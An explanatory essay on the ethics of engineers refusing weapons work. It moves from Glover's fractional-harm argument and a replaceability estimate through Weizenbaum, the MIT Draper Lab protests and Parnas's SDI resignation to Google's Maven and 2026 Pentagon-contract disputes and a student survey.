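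Glover also dealt with the excuse that one person's share of a large harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans and plainly leaves that person hungry. By the following week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before.

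Glover concluded that an unnoticeable harm still counts as a fraction of the whole:

harm from one act = total harm ÷ number of similar acts that cause it

Suppose 200 engineers each take 5 cm off a missile's average miss. Nobody could detect any one of these improvements, but together they reduce it by 10 m, which can be the difference between hitting a house and hitting its garden. On Glover's principle, each engineer has caused one two-hundredth of the extra damage. Equal shares are a poor measure of blame, as they were for the team of 1,000 engineers, but they show that a tiny contribution isn't zero.

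The principle applies to harms that come in degrees. It doesn't apply to an election that a candidate wins by 5,000 votes, where one vote more or less changes nothing. It also doesn't address replaceability, since another bandit may eat any bean that the first one leaves. For such cases Glover looked at side effects, especially how a refusal may influence other people, who may then influence others. He thought these effects make the excuse that one's act makes no difference true less often than people suppose, but still sometimes true.

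### What one refusal changes

A rough estimate shows when it is true. Suppose that an engineer's work on a guidance program would cause 10 wrongful deaths, spread evenly over the missile's ten years in service. If she refuses and nobody replaces her, those deaths don't happen. If somebody does replace her, the missile may arrive late, and the replacement may do the work better, worse or less carefully:

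deaths prevented = (chance of no replacement × 10) + chance of replacement × (deaths avoided by delay − extra deaths from the replacement's work)

Say that the chance of replacement is 90 per cent and that finding someone takes six months, which avoids half a death. The replacement is keener than she was and cares less about civilians, so his version causes two extra deaths:

(0.1 × 10) + 0.9 × (0.5 − 2) = −0.35

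Her refusal has made things slightly worse. The table shows the results for other chances and other replacements, all with a six-month delay. The less able replacement causes two fewer deaths than she would have.

| Chance of replacement | Keener, less careful replacement | Similar replacement | Less able replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 deaths prevented | 5.3 prevented | 6.3 prevented |
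| 80% | 0.8 prevented | 2.4 prevented | 4.0 prevented |
| 90% | 0.4 extra deaths | 1.5 prevented | 3.3 prevented |
| 99% | 1.4 extra deaths | 0.6 prevented | 2.6 prevented |

Whether refusing makes a difference depends mostly on how likely the engineer is to be replaced. If the chance is below about 87 per cent, refusing prevents deaths even if the replacement is keen. If it is close to 100 per cent, the effect depends almost entirely on who the replacement is, which is why the older chemist in Williams's example mentions the rival's zeal. The length of the delay matters much less, because doubling it from six months to a year prevents at most another half a death.

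Her effect on colleagues works differently. If there is a 30 per cent chance that her example leads one colleague to refuse as well, and his refusal would have the same effect as hers, the expected total grows by 30 per cent, whether it is a benefit or a harm. But if enough people leave, the employer runs out of replacements, which changes the most important number in the estimate.

These figures are invented, and an engineer will rarely know the real ones. A junior programmer at a large company is probably close to the bottom row, and one of the few people who understand a particular sensor may be close to the top. Someone who wants the job also has a motive to overestimate how easily the employer could replace her. If the work is on an interceptor that saves lives, refusing does harm instead of preventing it, and the harder she is to replace, the greater the harm.

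### "Not without us"

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, applied the argument to his whole profession. In his 1986 essay "Not Without Us", he wrote that nobody could develop the weapons then threatening mass murder without the earnest cooperation of computer professionals. If they all withdrew it, he argued, the arms race could not advance another step.

Engineers could stop a missile project if enough of them refused to work on it, but no single engineer could do so alone. Suppose a project needs 100 specialists and 1,000 people are qualified. If 900 refuse, the project can still fill every post, but one more refusal stops it. In practice the effects begin sooner, because the employer has to raise pay, accept weaker applicants and wait longer. But most of those who refuse early will see no result, which gives them a reason to give up.

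The usual objection to refusing weapons work is that it helps the enemy if only one side's engineers refuse. An American who refused in 1986 risked at most a job, while a Soviet engineer who refused publicly risked far more. A general refusal would therefore have weakened the freer country first. Today, the Russian army would not stop if every Ukrainian engineer refused to work on weapons.

Weizenbaum's supporters can answer that engineers on both sides use this argument, and that it leaves both worse off. Give each country a score for safety:

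- if neither builds a new weapon, each scores 3;
- if both build it, each scores 1;
- if only one builds it, the builder scores 4 and the other 0.

Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 it would get if neither built. A treaty that each side can verify, like the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, is a way to avoid this. Engineers can campaign for such a treaty and help design the inspections, but a strike by engineers in only one country isn't a substitute for it.

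The objection is convincing against a general refusal by one side. It is weaker against refusing to build a weapon that makes its owner less safe by giving a rival reason to launch at the first warning. Aldridge left Trident over a fear of this kind, and whether his reason was good did not depend on Soviet engineers resigning too.

### MIT gives up its missile laboratory

Students and staff at MIT tried collective protest in 1969. The university's Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed the guidance for Apollo, was working on Poseidon, a submarine missile with several warheads. On 4 March, students and teachers stopped their research for a day to discuss its military uses. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, then appointed a panel, which recommended keeping the laboratory and shifting it towards civilian work. In November, several hundred protesters picketed the building until police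 drove them away.

In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would separate from the laboratory, by then named after its founder, Charles Stark Draper. The laboratory became an independent non-profit company in 1973.

Draper's engineers went on to design the guidance for Trident, and the company still works on it. MIT also kept its Lincoln Laboratory, which continues to do military research. The protesters ended MIT's responsibility for Poseidon, which matters if they objected to the university's complicity, but they did little or nothing to reduce the number of accurate nuclear missiles. The linguist Noam Chomsky, a member of the panel, had opposed moving Draper out of MIT because he thought people could watch and challenge the work better while it was on campus. The outcome partly supports his view, since students have far less influence over an independent contractor than over their own university.

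### David Parnas and the software for a missile shield

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield that would make nuclear missiles useless. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky says he believes his June 1985 article in The Atlantic was the first in a popular magazine to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI.

David Parnas reached the same conclusion from inside the programme. He was a leading software engineer who had spent years advising the US Navy on aircraft software and had no objection to defence work. In 1985 he joined a panel advising on SDI's computing, for $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June, soon after the panel's first meeting, and sent a set of short papers explaining why nobody could build trustworthy software for the shield.

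Most engineered things change gradually, Parnas argued. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and holds twenty, it will hold fifteen. A program can work for ten and twenty and fail for fifteen, because each decision in the code can send it down a different path. A program with only 60 independent yes-or-no decisions has this many paths:

2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸

A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need more than 36 years. Engineers cope by releasing software, watching it fail and repairing it, but they couldn't do that with SDI. Its programmers couldn't know beforehand how enemy warheads and decoys would behave, or which of the shield's own satellites would survive. Nobody could test the software realistically without a nuclear war, and the attack would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas didn't expect artificial intelligence or mathematical proofs of correctness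 to help, because the main difficulty was knowing what the program ought to do.

The rest of the panel disagreed and reported that the software was feasible if designers split the system into loosely connected parts, so that the failure of one part wouldn't disable the others. Parnas answered that the parts would still need one another's data to work well.

The fact that interceptors have since stopped many missiles doesn't refute him, because he was writing about a shield that had to work almost perfectly the first time. Iron Dome's engineers, by contrast, could learn from thousands of rockets, most of which did limited damage. The clock error at Dhahran was the kind of fault he had warned about, because it did damage only when soldiers used the system in a way its designers hadn't expected.

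Parnas's resignation didn't stop SDI, which continued until 1993 and never produced the shield Reagan had described. The program's cost, its technical problems and the end of the Cold War probably mattered more than any one critic. But his case shows that the replaceability argument is incomplete. When an expert resigns and explains why, the public still has those reasons even if the government fills the position the next day.

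### Google and Project Maven

Google staff protested against two Pentagon contracts, one in 2018 and one in 2026, with very different results. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and Google became one of its contractors. When employees found out, about 4,000 signed a letter in 2018. The In These Times article *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* quotes the letter's opening demand, that Google "should not be in the business of war". Several people resigned.

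In response to the protest, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles ruling out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. It also dropped its bid for a $10 billion military contract that year. The Pentagon's drone operators still got the system, because other companies continued working on Maven. The data-analysis company Palantir later supplied much of the software.

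Google's withdrawal from Pentagon work in 2018 had one lasting effect on the Pentagon. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that some defence officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it might withdraw again.

By then Google had removed its pledge on weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory DeepMind, helped write the February 2025 announcement of the change.

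### The Pentagon contract of April 2026

In early 2026, during its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was pressing other AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. On 27 April hundreds of Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse classified military work. They warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), which quotes the letter. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the more than 600 signers included over 20 directors and vice presidents, and that Google signed the contract within hours.

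*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, under Google's agreement with the Pentagon, the company's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, said that Google must also adjust its safety filters if they block something lawful that the government wants to do. The models are far from missile guidance. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that they are too large and slow to run inside a drone, and that he was more worried about the precedent for later systems.

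Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. His plan relied on the same number as the estimate above. He thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers left but could hardly replace a few of its stars, so he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking for Dean's help and persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. In a shorter account for Transformer, Turner writes that he wanted Dean to threaten to leave.

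Turner also used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal for limits that Google could offer the Pentagon. It allowed uses such as missile defence but ruled out weapons that choose targets without human control. A review body under the chief scientist would check contracts, and managers who overruled it would have to tell the company's AI staff in a yearly report. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but he never received an assessment, and he left after Google signed.

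Turner infers that Dean never made the threat, because the contract contains no binding limits, but he doesn't know this and won't discuss what they said over lunch. It therefore remains untested whether one person who is very hard to replace could have stopped the deal. Dean did leave in August, but *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports his departure as part of a wider upheaval at DeepMind, and Turner notes that no public information connects it with the Pentagon.

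Others did give the contract as their reason. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of Android phones, resigned. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, writes that she had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holidays, and asked colleagues in her farewell letter to "stay human".

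Staff in Britain also tried to organise, asking DeepMind in May to recognise two unions. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports that they wanted the American and Israeli militaries to stop using Google's AI. Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) reports that theirs would be the first union at any leading AI laboratory. A union could make later protests harder to ignore, but the Pentagon contract was still in force when Liguori resigned.

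### Why the 2026 protest failed, and the case for the managers

The 2026 protest was much smaller for the size of the company. About 4,000 of some 85,000 employees signed the Maven letter. By early May 2026 the new letter had around 1,000 signatures, in a company of roughly 190,000:

4,000 ÷ 85,000 ≈ 4.7 per cent

1,000 ÷ 190,000 ≈ 0.5 per cent

Some staff had never heard of the letter. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after that dispute, which made organising harder. Layoffs had also weakened employees' position. The Next Web (2026) adds that Google could easily give up a few million dollars from Maven, while the market for classified AI is now worth tens of billions.

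Google's managers, who told staff that the company "proudly" works with the military, have a reasonable case. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon would have had capable models without Google's, and Anthropic's treatment showed that a company could suffer for refusing. Hassabis argues that AI companies have to work with governments for democratic values to prevail. He says that Google's principles haven't changed and that it still asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms.

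Turner answers that Google could have supplied the military with useful AI and still ruled out the worst uses. He also doubts that the company can weigh benefits against harms when secrecy prevents it from seeing what the Pentagon is doing with its models. He argues that a promise to decide case by case isn't a principle, because principles are meant to bind people before the pressure starts. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing has changed, because Google deleted an explicit ban on weapons.

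The managers have the stronger argument on replaceability. Turner himself accepts that xAI would have supplied its models whatever Google did. He hopes that Google could have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic that the government would have found hard to punish. But OpenAI had signed two months before Google, and a coalition would have needed at least two of the three to refuse together.

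### What computer science students choose

Google could replace most of the people who left if graduates are as willing to work there as *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The study surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, and its main results cover the 90 who were in their final year or had just finished.

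Forty-eight per cent of these respondents had no concern about people using their work for military purposes, and 30 per cent were concerned or strongly concerned. About two-thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. They ranked pay first and ethics last among six considerations in choosing a job.

The researchers then looked for people whose applications conflicted with their own stated concerns about military work or other issues, such as privacy and the environment, and showed them examples of what the companies had done. Only 55 per cent said they were now less likely to apply. Some needed a job too badly to be selective. Several who were worried about military work said it depended on their team, and one would have felt differently if the companies "directly developed arms".

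Many used the replaceability argument. One wrote that the company would otherwise hire a cheaper worker from India who would do much worse work. This is prejudiced, and it is also a bad argument for taking a harmful job, because refusing prevents more harm if the replacement would do the job worse, as the last column of the table shows.

The sample is small, and people chose whether to take part, so the percentages may not hold for students in general. Applying to Google is also very different from agreeing to write missile software. Still, the results suggest that employers can easily find junior staff for general work that an army may use.

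The responses also suggest why collective refusal is rare. Respondents guessed that 17 per cent of people in their field were concerned about military use, but 30 per cent of respondents were concerned themselves. People who wrongly believe that few others share their concern have little reason to organise. Abdalla and colleagues point to an earlier review of computing ethics courses that found no syllabus covering military uses of technology, so students may seldom hear what their classmates think about them.

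### Refusing, staying, protesting and leaving

Quiet refusals achieve the least. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left the atomic bomb project at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. He didn't tell his colleagues the real reason, and they finished the weapon without him. His decades of public campaigning against nuclear weapons, which earned him a share of the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, almost certainly achieved more than his departure did. A quiet refusal still keeps a person from taking part in something she thinks is wrong, which is what mattered most to Williams.

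Staying gives an engineer information and a voice, but the results are hard to see. Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an internal ethics review, so people inside the company can sometimes block a weapons project. But Google also signed a contract that conceals later uses from any such review. An engineer who stays can always say that things would have been worse without her. She can test this by deciding in advance what she expects to change and by when, and leaving if it doesn't happen.

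Joint protest has the best record, because in 2018 it changed the policy of a very large company for almost seven years. It worked when many people joined in and the contract was small. Protesters can also lose their jobs. In These Times reports that Microsoft dismissed Hossam Nasr in October 2024, a day after he organised a vigil on its campus for people killed in Gaza. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers. The newspaper's evidence probably influenced the decision more than the protests did, but the company was under pressure from both at the same time.

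Resigning publicly has rarely stopped a project, and it works best when the person knows something that outsiders don't. Parnas could explain a technical flaw, and Turner could describe how senior staff had handled his proposal. An engineer on a classified missile program may be legally barred from giving such details. She also has the most influence before her employer signs the contract, when managers can still change the terms to keep her. By the time Turner, Mayrhofer and Liguori left, Google had already decided that it could do without people who objected.
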